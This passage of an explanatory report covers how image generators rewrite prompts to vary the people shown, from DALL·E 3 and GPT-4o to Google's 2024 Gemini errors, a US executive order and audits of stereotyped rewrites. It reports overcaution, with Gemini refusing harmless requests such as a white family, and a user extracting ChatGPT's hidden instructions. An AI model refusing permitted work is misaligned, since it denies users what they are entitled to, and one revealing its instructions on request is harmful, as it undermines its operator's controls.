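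Adding a word to a prompt can also make the pictures less varied in other ways. DALL·E 2's pictures for "female announcer" showed mostly women of East Asian appearance and varied little. A system that added "female" to half the requests for announcers would improve gender balance, but the women in its pictures would be needlessly alike.

Naik and Nushi used FID to compare generated pictures with photographs from an image search for the same words. The pictures usually matched the photographs better when the prompt named the gender the generator already favoured. They suspect that low variety was one of the main reasons for the worse scores with the other gender, though FID alone can't confirm this.

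### Written instructions in DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI used a language model to add words to prompts. The user writes to ChatGPT, which turns a vague request into a detailed prompt and passes it to the image generator. After early testers' pictures showed mostly young white women, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe a wider range of people.

Unlike a fixed list of words, a language model can take the meaning of a request into account, but it can also get that meaning wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a prompt about tiny potato kings and their palace. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park also changed the blurred scenery behind him.

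OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting step and scored how well each followed its guidelines. The scores have no meaning except relative to each other:

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Improved | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The company launched the version that scored 64.0 because a second rewrite would have made the system slower and more complex. Better instructions alone had added only about three points. The test scored only the text of the rewritten prompts, so it didn't measure who appeared in the pictures.

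OpenAI didn't publish the instructions, but users could extract them. In December 2023, Derek Leben got ChatGPT to repeat the text it had received before his message. Conitzer and Leben reproduced part of it in an article on an Oxford University website. ChatGPT had to state a descent and a gender for each person, use all descents "with EQUAL probability", and avoid the words "various" and "diverse". It also had to avoid giving everyone in the same occupation the same gender or race.

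This target differs from the one OpenAI announced in 2022, since equal shares for each descent are far from the actual shares in the world's population. The results also depend on which descents are listed. The six examples in the instructions included both "Caucasian" and "White" but no East Asian descent, so a model that chose evenly among them would have made a third of all people white and none East Asian.

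Conitzer and Leben use American doctors to show how much the choice of target matters. Equal shares for five racial groups would make 20% of the pictured doctors Black. Matching the US population would make it about 14%, matching the country's actual doctors about 6%, and doing nothing perhaps less. They see the best case for matching either the population or the profession, though they allow that someone might argue for going further to make up for past unfairness.

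A month later, the rule had disappeared from the instructions. Conitzer and Leben don't know why, but they noticed the effect in pictures of groups of scientists and basketball players.

Jeremy Baum and John Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 that spring. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, reports that all 20 pictures they made of "a successful person" appeared to show a young white man. The rewritten prompts described tailored suits, luxury watches and city views, but none mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the generator filled these in.

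Getting 20 men in 20 pictures is enough to rule out gender balance, because a generator with even odds would do this only about once in a million attempts. It doesn't prove that the generator drew only men, since one that drew women 10% of the time would still produce 20 men in 12% of such tests.

ChatGPT treated requests for groups differently. When asked for "a group of rich people", it wrote "a diverse group" in the prompt, and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. When asked for "rich people", it added nothing about diversity, and the pictures again showed little ethnic variety.

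### One picture or many

"Diverse" has an obvious meaning for a group but hardly any for one person. For a picture of five scientists, the language model can describe five different people in one prompt, and anyone can see in the picture whether it worked. A picture of one scientist can't be balanced this way, so variety can only appear across many requests. These usually come from different users in separate conversations, and the model has no access to what it drew for anyone else.

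The model therefore has to choose a description at random each time, using the target shares as probabilities. If it always picked the most suitable description, everyone who asked for a scientist would get the same one, however well the model understood the request.

Asking a language model to choose the description is risky, because its words follow the probabilities it learned in training, and an instruction to use equal probabilities may shift these without making them equal. It is safer to choose the description with a random number generator and insert it into the prompt, much as Fair Diffusion picks a gender for each picture.

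Letting the image generator choose which race or gender to depict can go badly wrong. *DebiasPI* (2025) gave DALL·E 3 a list of races, or of combinations of gender and race, in one prompt. In 93 of 200 cases, it drew two panels showing a person before and after career success. Sometimes the two panels showed people of different races or genders. The skin tone changed in 14 pictures, always from darker to lighter.

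Random choice also makes it hard for any one user to tell whether the system works. If the target is 6% Black doctors, 29% of users who ask for 20 doctors will see no Black doctor, even if the system works as intended.

Users who want consistency may dislike the added descriptions. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) relays a July 2022 complaint from a user whose storyboard characters changed ethnicity from one picture to the next.

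### GPT-4o and later models

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, its main model at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) provides far better evidence than the 12-fold figure. It compares the two systems on prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "a doctor" or "three construction workers", with 20 attempts per prompt. In the table, an entropy of 1 means an even spread.

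| Measure | One person, DALL·E 3 | One person, GPT-4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| White people | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
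| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Skin tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, and both systems produced more varied pictures of groups than of single people. But for 54% of the prompts about one person, all 20 of GPT-4o's pictures showed the same gender.

That result is poor given how lenient the test is. A prompt counts as varied if a single picture out of 20 differs from the rest, so a generator that drew 95% men would pass 64% of the time. Prompts for groups pass even more easily, since one picture of a man and a woman together is enough.

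The entropy figures also show that results for individual prompts can be strongly skewed even when the overall results are more mixed. If every prompt had produced 21% women, the gender entropy would have been 0.74. OpenAI's figure of 0.27 appears to be an average over prompts, and it is much lower because most of the women came from a minority of prompts. Someone who repeatedly asked for the same occupation would usually see much less variety than the overall share suggests.

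Most of the gains in racial diversity went to Black people, whose share in pictures of individuals rose from 0% to 19%. The share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. Indian people made up 2%, and Southeast Asian people 0%. More than half of the world's population lives in Asia, so the pictures were still far from the aim OpenAI had set in 2022.

In this test, 86% of the people DALL·E 3 depicted were men, although OpenAI's 2023 system card had described its pictures as tending to show women. The early testers chose their own prompts, and they may well have asked for fewer doctors and more portraits. A generator can lean towards women in one set of prompts and towards men in another, so any single figure for its gender bias depends heavily on the prompts.

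OpenAI acknowledged that the outputs still mostly favoured men. It planned to add more varied examples to the later stages of training, and to track progress using the entropy and the share of varied prompts. It wrote that its data don't imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wanted pictures to fit each user's location. That would replace one global target with many local ones, and users in a fairly uniform country might see less variety.

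The greater variety did not come at the cost of accuracy where the prompt determined who should appear. On prompts such as "the founding fathers", the people matched expectations 97% of the time, up from 92% with DALL·E 3. (Google's Gemini had failed publicly on this kind of prompt a year earlier.)

The card doesn't explain how much of the improvement came from the new generator, its training or prompt rewriting. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's API still revised image prompts automatically in November 2026, but it also returned the revised text, so developers no longer have to infer the changes from signs.

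Outsiders have less evidence about the pictures themselves. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* cover dangerous and prohibited images in detail, but neither includes any measure of demographic variety, so we can't tell from them whether the gains of 2025 lasted.

### Letting the user choose the target

OpenAI chose the target in all these versions and usually did not disclose it. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) proposes target-based prompting, in which the user chooses the target and can check the result against it.

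The user might ask for equal shares, or for the mix of people in an occupation in a particular country. For the second, a language model looks up the shares and returns them with its sources and a confidence score. If it finds no reliable figures, as with "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares of six skin types unless the user prefers something else.

The program then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and divides the pictures among the groups. If qᵢ is the target share of group i and the user wants N pictures, group i gets about qᵢ · N of them. Because the quotas are fixed, the method needs no random choice, but it only works when the user asks for a set of pictures at once.

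Nizam and Davis tested four generators on 30 occupations, with 50 pictures per occupation before the treatment and 50 after. A program measured each face's skin tone and classified it as light, medium or dark. The error is the discrepancy squared. The table gives results for Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, with equal shares as the target.

| Method | High-status occupations | Moderate-status occupations | Low-status occupations |
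|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |

Target-based prompting had the lowest error except in moderate-status occupations, where Fair Diffusion did better. EntiGen, which adds fixed phrases to the prompt, and ITI-GEN, which learns its additions from reference pictures, both did worse than leaving the prompt unchanged. With EntiGen, 93% of the people in low-status occupations had dark skin. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the generator responds strongly to words for dark skin and hardly at all to words for light skin.

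The success of their own method is therefore a little surprising, since it uses such words too. They credit the fixed quotas, but a quota only controls how many pictures each prompt gets, and the generator still has to follow the prompt.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Before treatment, 69% of the people in high-status occupations had the second-lightest of the six skin types and under 2% had one of the two darkest. Those shares imply an error of at least 0.22, but the paper reports 0.179. Some of its percentage improvements for DALL·E 2 also don't match the errors listed beside them. The direction of the change is still clear enough, since the share with the second-lightest type fell to 27% and the share with the two darkest rose to 30%.

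Before any treatment, DALL·E 2 had the lowest average error of the four generators, 0.029, about the same as Realistic Vision's after treatment. This contrasts sharply with the earlier audits, a difference Nizam and Davis don't discuss. OpenAI's own additions to prompts may have been active by then, or measuring the colour of a face may give different results from judging a person's race.

People can also use the method to reduce variety. In one test, the target assigned most or all of the pictures to a single group, and the skin tones shifted to match. Nizam and Davis included this test to show that the system follows instructions, and they acknowledge that someone could use it to exclude people. An explicit target at least makes such a choice visible.

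They measured only skin tone and did not check whether the added descriptions also changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings. OpenAI's example of the elderly man in the park suggests that the descriptions might.

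## Google Gemini in 2024: variety where the prompt ruled it out

Adding variety to pictures of people makes them wrong when the prompt already determines who should appear. This happened publicly in February 2024, when Google's chatbot Gemini drew a Black man and an Asian woman as German soldiers of 1943. The system aimed for a balanced mix of people even when prompts called for historical accuracy.

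### From launch to pause

On 1 February 2024, Google added free image generation to Bard, the chatbot it soon renamed Gemini. The pictures came from Google's Imagen 2 model. Google promised "wide-ranging visuals" and filters against pictures of named people in its launch announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*.

Later that month, a former Google employee complained on X that Gemini would hardly draw white people, and posted its results for prompts such as "a Swedish woman". Other users, many of them right-wing critics of Google, then asked for historical figures. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes one widely shared post with four portraits of "a Founding Father of America". They showed a Native American man, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin. The same account posted images of an Indian woman as pope and a Black woman as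 a Viking.

In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson reports that journalists at The Verge reproduced some of these errors. One of them reproduced the images of German soldiers. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got what looked like Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. But a request for "the Founding Fathers" produced groups of almost only white men, so the errors didn't appear every time.

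Google admitted the inaccuracies on 21 February and stopped Gemini from generating images of people the next day. On 27 February, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". He also promised new launch procedures and more testing in the memo, which is quoted in Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024).

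It is hard to say how common the problem was, because people shared the most striking pictures. A Washington Post reporter still got white people for prompts including an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, where a range of people would have been appropriate.

### What Google confirmed and what reporters inferred

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on 23 February, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) attributed the problem to two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

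Besides the wrong pictures caused by the tuning, Gemini's excess caution led it to refuse some requests altogether. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes screenshots in which Gemini declined to draw a white family, saying it couldn't generate images that specified race. It did draw a Black man and woman when asked for a Black family, although its reason for refusing the first request applied equally to the second.

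Raghavan did not explain what "tuned" meant. It could refer to further training, written instructions or both. He didn't mention prompt rewriting, which reporters inferred. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) argues that Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to requests before passing them to Imagen 2, much as OpenAI had done with DALL·E 2. Some of the evidence was weak. For example, one user claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process, but a chatbot can easily make up an explanation of how it works.

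In a small test for *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024), a Tom's Guide reporter asked ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, for people from medieval England and got historically plausible pictures. This suggests that the errors came from something Google had added for Gemini, though ImageFX may have had its own additions. Google's later measurements fit this explanation. *Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report on the next generator, found that Imagen 2 strongly favoured light-skinned men in pictures of people at work. A model with that bias seems unlikely to draw four non-white Founding Fathers without added instructions.

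Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Gemini might have added words to users' prompts or re-ranked its images, for example by making ten and showing the four with the darkest skin. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

Re-ranking alone is a poor explanation for the Founding Fathers pictures, because it can only promote pictures that the generator has already made. If Imagen 2 drew a non-white Founding Father 10% of the time, only about 1.3% of requests would produce the four non-white candidates out of ten needed to fill all four places. Gemini's text also introduced the senators as "diverse", which suggests that a language model was involved. Rewriting is therefore the most likely mechanism, but Raghavan does not confirm it in his account.

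### A target that depends on the prompt

The bias formula of Kim and colleagues already allows for cases like these, because its target T(a | y) depends on the prompt y. A system with one target for everything instead uses the same shares, T₀(a), whatever the prompt. A simple correction is to weight each group by how well it fits the prompt:

T(a | y) = T₀(a) · c(a, y) / Σ_b T₀(b) · c(b, y)

Here c(a, y) is 0 if the prompt rules out group a and 1 if the prompt is fully compatible with it. Dividing by the sum over all groups b makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a developer wants equal shares of four racial groups whenever the prompt leaves race open:

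| Prompt | What determines race | Share of white people the prompt calls for | Share under one fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Nothing | 25%, by the developer's choice | 25% |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | The word "white" | 100% | 25% |
| A German soldier from 1943 | Historical knowledge | Close to 100% | 25% |

For the dog walker, every c is 1 and the formula returns the developer's default shares. For the veterinarian, c is 1 for white people and 0 for everyone else. But the prompt doesn't mention gender, so a default of half women and half men should still apply. A system therefore has to decide separately for each attribute whether the default applies.

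For the soldier, the weights have to be based on history. If c is 1 for white people and 0.01 for each of the other groups, the target is about 97% white. A system that doesn't account for the context sets every c to 1 and gets roughly three in four pictures wrong. If it shows four pictures at a time, only about one user in 256 will see no errors. Yet it would score perfectly on group balance, because its discrepancy from the developer's even target would be zero.

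This also helps explain the uproar over the pictures. One picture of a Black soldier in a 1943 German uniform is visibly wrong, whereas a skew towards white engineers shows only across many pictures.

### Why context is hard to detect

A program can look for words such as "white", "Black" or "woman" and leave prompts that contain them unchanged. That would work for the veterinarian but not for the soldier, since "a German soldier from 1943" contains no word for race. Adding "from the 1800s" to "a US senator" also rules out women, though the added words contain no word for gender.

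Even someone who knows the history can't always say how often each group should appear in the images. The Washington Post pointed out that the Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but that observers in 2024 considered several Black cardinals from African countries contenders. A Black man is therefore a reasonable answer to "an image of a pope" if the prompt gives no date. Archaeologists have also found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, so a Black Viking is unusual but possible.

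The same difficulty arises with present-day places. Baum and Villasenor note, for example, that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo need different mixes of people. "An American woman", one of the prompts that started the argument about Gemini, refers to a very mixed population, and a few pictures can't represent all of it.

A language model can supply much of the relevant history, so a developer might simply instruct it to check the context before adding any descriptions. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested a similar approach with DALL·E 3. They couldn't include Gemini because Google had paused its pictures of people. They compiled 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants, and GPT-4o used Wikipedia to label which races or genders had taken part. Two people checked 100 entries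 on race and judged about 92.5% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked for pictures of the participants with and without an instruction to show diverse people. They used two wordings of that instruction, both from earlier work. A classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial groups. In the table, accuracy is the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly included or left out. The last column gives the average number of racial groups in a picture minus the number that took part in the event.

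| Instructions | Accuracy, first and second wording | Surplus racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6%, 56.4% | 2.0, 2.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8%, 62.9% | 1.5, 1.6 |
| With facts a language model recalled | 66.1%, 60.9% | 1.5, 1.8 |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 68.6%, 69.5% | 1.0, 1.0 |

The diversity instruction lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. It increased the number of racial groups shown in 55% of the race cases, and accuracy also fell in nearly two thirds of those cases.

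Accuracy was already low without the instruction. This may be partly because OpenAI's API can rewrite prompts itself, and partly because a classifier that mislabels one face in a crowd can record a group that isn't in the image. The change in accuracy when the instruction is added is therefore more informative than the accuracy itself.

Wan and colleagues stress the limits of step-by-step reasoning. In some cases, the language model identified that only men had taken part in an event but still planned to add women, because it had been instructed to aim for diversity. The results for race were better than these cases suggest. Reasoning recovered most or nearly all of the lost accuracy, though not reliably.

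Retrieved facts worked best, but the test favours them because the method found its Wikipedia passages with the same search procedure that had supplied the evidence for the correct answers. A real product would also have to detect which prompts are historical, which this test didn't require because all its prompts were.

### The return of people and what later tests found

Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in late February that a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly". He said Google hoped to restore it within a couple of weeks, but it took six months.

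Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people at the end of August 2024 with Imagen 3, first for paying users and only in English. Google's *New in Gemini* lists the remaining limits: no photorealistic identifiable people, no minors, and no excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its test prompts and its red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. It didn't explain how Gemini would determine which prompts should produce images of a range of people.

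The Imagen 3 technical report gives results for open prompts. A Google team that had not developed the model generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and classified the people in them by appearance. The skin tone scale runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

| Result | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tones 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
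| Skin tones 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Women | 30% | 36% |
| Women who looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |
| Men who looked under 35 | 64% | 60% |

The newer model was more balanced on every measure, but its pictures still showed mostly men and light-skinned people, and hardly anyone with the darkest skin. In another test, on general prompts for people, the share of prompts whose pictures all showed the same gender fell from 50% to 15%, but the overall share of women rose only from 33% to 38%. Many prompts probably went from showing a single gender to including a few people of the other, which is still far from an even mix.

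Google published much less about historical prompts. Its testers looked for mismatches between the pictures and the group that a prompt specified, either directly or through its historical or cultural context. They reported that the model "matched user expected behavior", but gave no error rate or number of prompts. That is disappointing, because these mismatches had led Google to withdraw the feature. OpenAI at least published a figure for GPT-4o on such prompts, the 97% in its 2025 system card.

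An outside audit from early 2026 found very little variety in a later Google model. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 1,600 pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". A classifier labelled 93.7% of the people as women and 95.9% as white, and none as Black or Asian. Their average apparent age was 26.5. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced a similar share of white people (96.9%) but mostly men (70.6%).

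The gender skew is too large for classifier error to explain. The racial result is less certain, because Balestri separately measured skin colour in Google's pictures and found a wider range than the label "white" suggests. Make-up and warm lighting may explain some of that range, or the classifier may have labelled people with medium skin tones as white.

Balestri used Google's developer interface, so the results may not apply to the Gemini app, where a chatbot can add to the request. The audit's prompts and classifiers also differ from those in Google's own tests, so it can't show that variety fell after Imagen 3. It included no historical prompts, so it can't show whether Google's models now make fewer historical errors.

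### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as an ideology that distorts AI outputs. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name Gemini, but the same figures appeared in the viral posts of Gemini's pictures. A second example, a model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements, resembles the refusals that Fox Business reported.

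Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires factual and historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The complaint about truth is sound for the historical pictures, as Google conceded. People who care about discrimination have their own reason to object, because a picture of women of colour in the Senate of the 1800s hides the fact that the Senate excluded them, as Robertson points out. But the order goes further than the evidence on the cause. It attributes the errors to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, while Raghavan described a failure to foresee exceptions. The plausible pictures from ImageFX also suggest that the problem lay outside the image model.

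The order also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI. Read broadly, this would cover adjusting images of the dog walker as well as the soldier, and unadjusted output would count as neutral. But unadjusted output can also fail the order's own standard of accuracy. The Washington Post had earlier found that Stable Diffusion XL showed only non-white people, most of them dark-skinned, as recipients of social services. According to the Census Bureau, 63% of food stamp recipients were white.

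The disagreement is harder to settle when a prompt has no fact to check against. No statistic determines who "someone walking a dog" should be, so a developer who leaves the model alone is still choosing a target, which is whatever mix of people the training happened to produce. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* makes a practical argument for variety in such cases. A chatbot usually doesn't know who is using it, so showing several different people makes it more likely that one picture will suit the user. An opponent can reasonably reply that the company should say what it is adding. The order allows for this by letting vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts and similar documents.

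The order's binding rules are narrower than its examples, because they cover only models that generate "natural-language responses", which leaves out a system that only makes pictures. The director of the Office of Management and Budget issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and to amend existing contracts where practicable. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance, "where practicable", to decide which documents to request.

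Vendors must supply basic documents, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, but the guidance does not require models to pass any test. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The White House still listed the guidance in July 2026. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office changes the date.

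## Hidden prompt rewriting as a source of stereotypes

Companies introduced prompt rewriting partly to vary the people in generated images, but it can also add stereotypes. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) includes two examples. After a Finnish-language request for a lawyer in Finland, GPT Image 1.5's rewritten prompt described a lawyer in a dark suit on a Nordic street, with snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL·E 3's rewritten prompt put the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House and added a koala in a eucalyptus tree.

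Developers who use the API can read this text, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, but most users never see it because web pages usually show only the picture. An audit of the pictures alone can't show whether the koala came from the rewriter or the image model.

### The WORLDVIEW prompts

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short English prompts for everyday things such as "a living room", with 20 prompts in each of 14 areas of life, including housing, work, religion and advertising. They submitted each prompt in English with no country, to get the system's default. They then added a country or territory and translated the prompt into a language people use there. Native speakers checked the translations. With 31 pairings of language and place, their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, has 8,960 prompts. (Switzerland appears three times, in German, French and Italian.)

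The researchers ran it on DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. They also planned to test xAI's generator, but it stopped returning its rewritten prompts before they could.

DALL·E 3's rewriter adds details even when the prompt names no place. For "a family", it described an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern. The rewriter seems to have followed an instruction to vary people's descent by applying it to each person separately. WORLDVIEW measures how the additions change when the prompt names a place.

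Some requests produced no text to measure because DALL·E 3 refused them. It refused 72% of the political prompts for mainland China and 50% of those for Russia, but less than 17% of those for English-speaking countries.

### Scoring a rewrite

The first score, markedness, measures how far a rewrite departs from the default. The score compares the embedding of the rewrite without a country, e₀, with that of the rewrite for country c, e_c:

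M = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

Identical rewrites score 0. Urman and colleagues average the score over all prompts for a place. A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a living room in Morocco should differ from the default.

The second score, flattening, is meant to detect a narrow vocabulary that turns up whatever the topic. The program lists the words that the rewriter added and gives each one a TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are common for one place and rare for the others. It then computes

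F = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of different added words with a TF-IDF score above a threshold. Spread is the share of prompts where the rewriter added at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Suppose a rewriter adds 500 different words for a country, 100 of them score above the threshold, and it adds at least one of the top ten to 252 of the 280 prompts. Prevalence is then 0.2, spread is 0.9, and the flattening score is 0.55.

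Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but their formula takes the ordinary average of the two, which doesn't penalise lopsided scores as they say it does. Scores of 0.2 and 0.9 give the same result as 0.55 and 0.55. The geometric mean, which they rejected, would lower the first result to 0.42. Prevalence is also a less informative sign of narrowness than spread, because a rewriter with a rich and accurate vocabulary for each country would score high on prevalence.

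### The American default and the snow in Finland

On all three systems, the United States was closest to the default, with markedness between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland in Finnish was furthest away, at up to 0.47 with DALL·E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were almost as far. Some of the United States' distance from the default is probably due to chance, since a language model rarely rewrites the same prompt the same way twice.

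Language complicates the comparison. The default, American and British prompts were all in English, while the Finnish ones differed from the default in both language and place. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 always returned English text, but GPT Image 1.5 returned 52.6% of its rewrites in other languages, and the researchers machine-translated these. A few of the supposedly distinctive words for China, such as "locate" and "tidy", look like artifacts of the translation.

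Still, *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) also reports that image generators tend to produce modern, American-looking pictures when the prompt names no country.

Places ranked differently on flattening. The most flattened were Swiss and Nordic, although the paper's abstract emphasises non-Western places. Swedish prompts about Finland scored 0.55 with GPT Image 1.5, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every language and system. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. In the most flattened places, only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts.

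This doesn't mean that "snow" or "chalet" appeared in nearly every prompt. If ten words each appeared in a fifth of the rewrites, independently of each other, 89% of the rewrites would contain at least one. But the words for Finland are hardly independent, since all three systems had "snow", "winter", "pine" and "nordic" in their top ten, which together describe a single scene. For Switzerland, the systems shared "alps", "chalet" and "snow", and for Egypt "pyramid", "palm" and "desert". A request for a person doing sports in Egypt, which has nothing to do with history or tourism, still produced a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background.

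### Testing the effect on pictures

A stereotyped rewrite matters less if the image model would have drawn the same thing anyway. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher found in *SoS* (2026) that image models often drew snowy forests when the prompt was in Finnish. One version of Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of the pictures made from Finnish prompts. Some of the snowy scenery must therefore come from the image models themselves.

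To separate the two sources, Urman and colleagues took prompts that GPT Image 1.5 had rewritten and gave both the original and rewritten versions to two open image models that have no rewriter, FLUX.2 Dev and SDXL Lightning, a fast version of SDXL. They kept all other settings the same and used only the English prompts for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, so that differences in language would not affect the results. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, described every picture, and the researchers computed their scores from the descriptions.

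| Country | SDXL Lightning, original → rewritten | FLUX.2 Dev, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 → 1.02 | 1.01 → 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 → 0.96 | 0.85 → 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.63 → 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.98 |

The flattening score rose in all eight comparisons. Some values are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the scores are apparently sums of prevalence and spread. They can't be compared with the 0.55 for Finland.

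The averages also hide a large difference between countries. The United Kingdom accounts for about half of the total rise with SDXL Lightning and four fifths with FLUX.2. The score hardly changed in the American pictures.

With FLUX.2, the word "union", mostly from "Union Jack", appeared in 12% of the descriptions of British pictures made from original prompts and 40% of those made from rewritten ones. "Rain" rose from 0% to 9% in the same descriptions. Mentions of deserts rose from 0% to 14% for the Australian pictures, and "suburban" rose from 2% to 13% for the American ones. Each pair of pictures came from the same basic prompt and image model, so the rewriting is the only plausible cause of these differences.

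India is a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis (a traditional men's garment) even from the original prompts. Rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. With SDXL Lightning, the word "unpaved" had appeared in 7% of the descriptions of Indian pictures, and it disappeared after rewriting. Unpaved streets are also a stereotype of India, and a less flattering one than marigolds, so rewriting may have replaced one stereotype with another, although Urman and colleagues treat the change as the loss of a generic detail.

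### How far the result extends

The test establishes a causal effect for four countries and one rewriter, the small language model GPT-5.4 nano. A larger model might add fewer clichés, or more elaborate ones. OpenAI now offers newer image models in its GPT Image 2.5 series.

The descriptions are another weak point, because Qwen2.5-VL may notice a Union Jack more readily than an ordinary curtain. Urman and colleagues checked 150 pictures from the three commercial systems by hand and found no case where Qwen2.5-VL had invented a cultural detail. The same model described both sets of pictures, so a constant bias would largely cancel out in the comparison.

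They also ran a smaller test on Switzerland, one of the most flattened places. They made pictures from prompts in German, French and Italian, from the same prompts in English, and from rewritten versions of the English prompts. Pictures from the rewritten prompts were a median distance of 0.78 from the default with SDXL Lightning and 0.69 with FLUX.2. These numbers are hard to interpret, since pictures from the original prompts in the main test were already 0.53 to 0.78 away. The words added by the rewriting are better evidence of stereotyping. They included "fondue" and "lederhosen", and lederhosen are more Bavarian and Austrian than Swiss.

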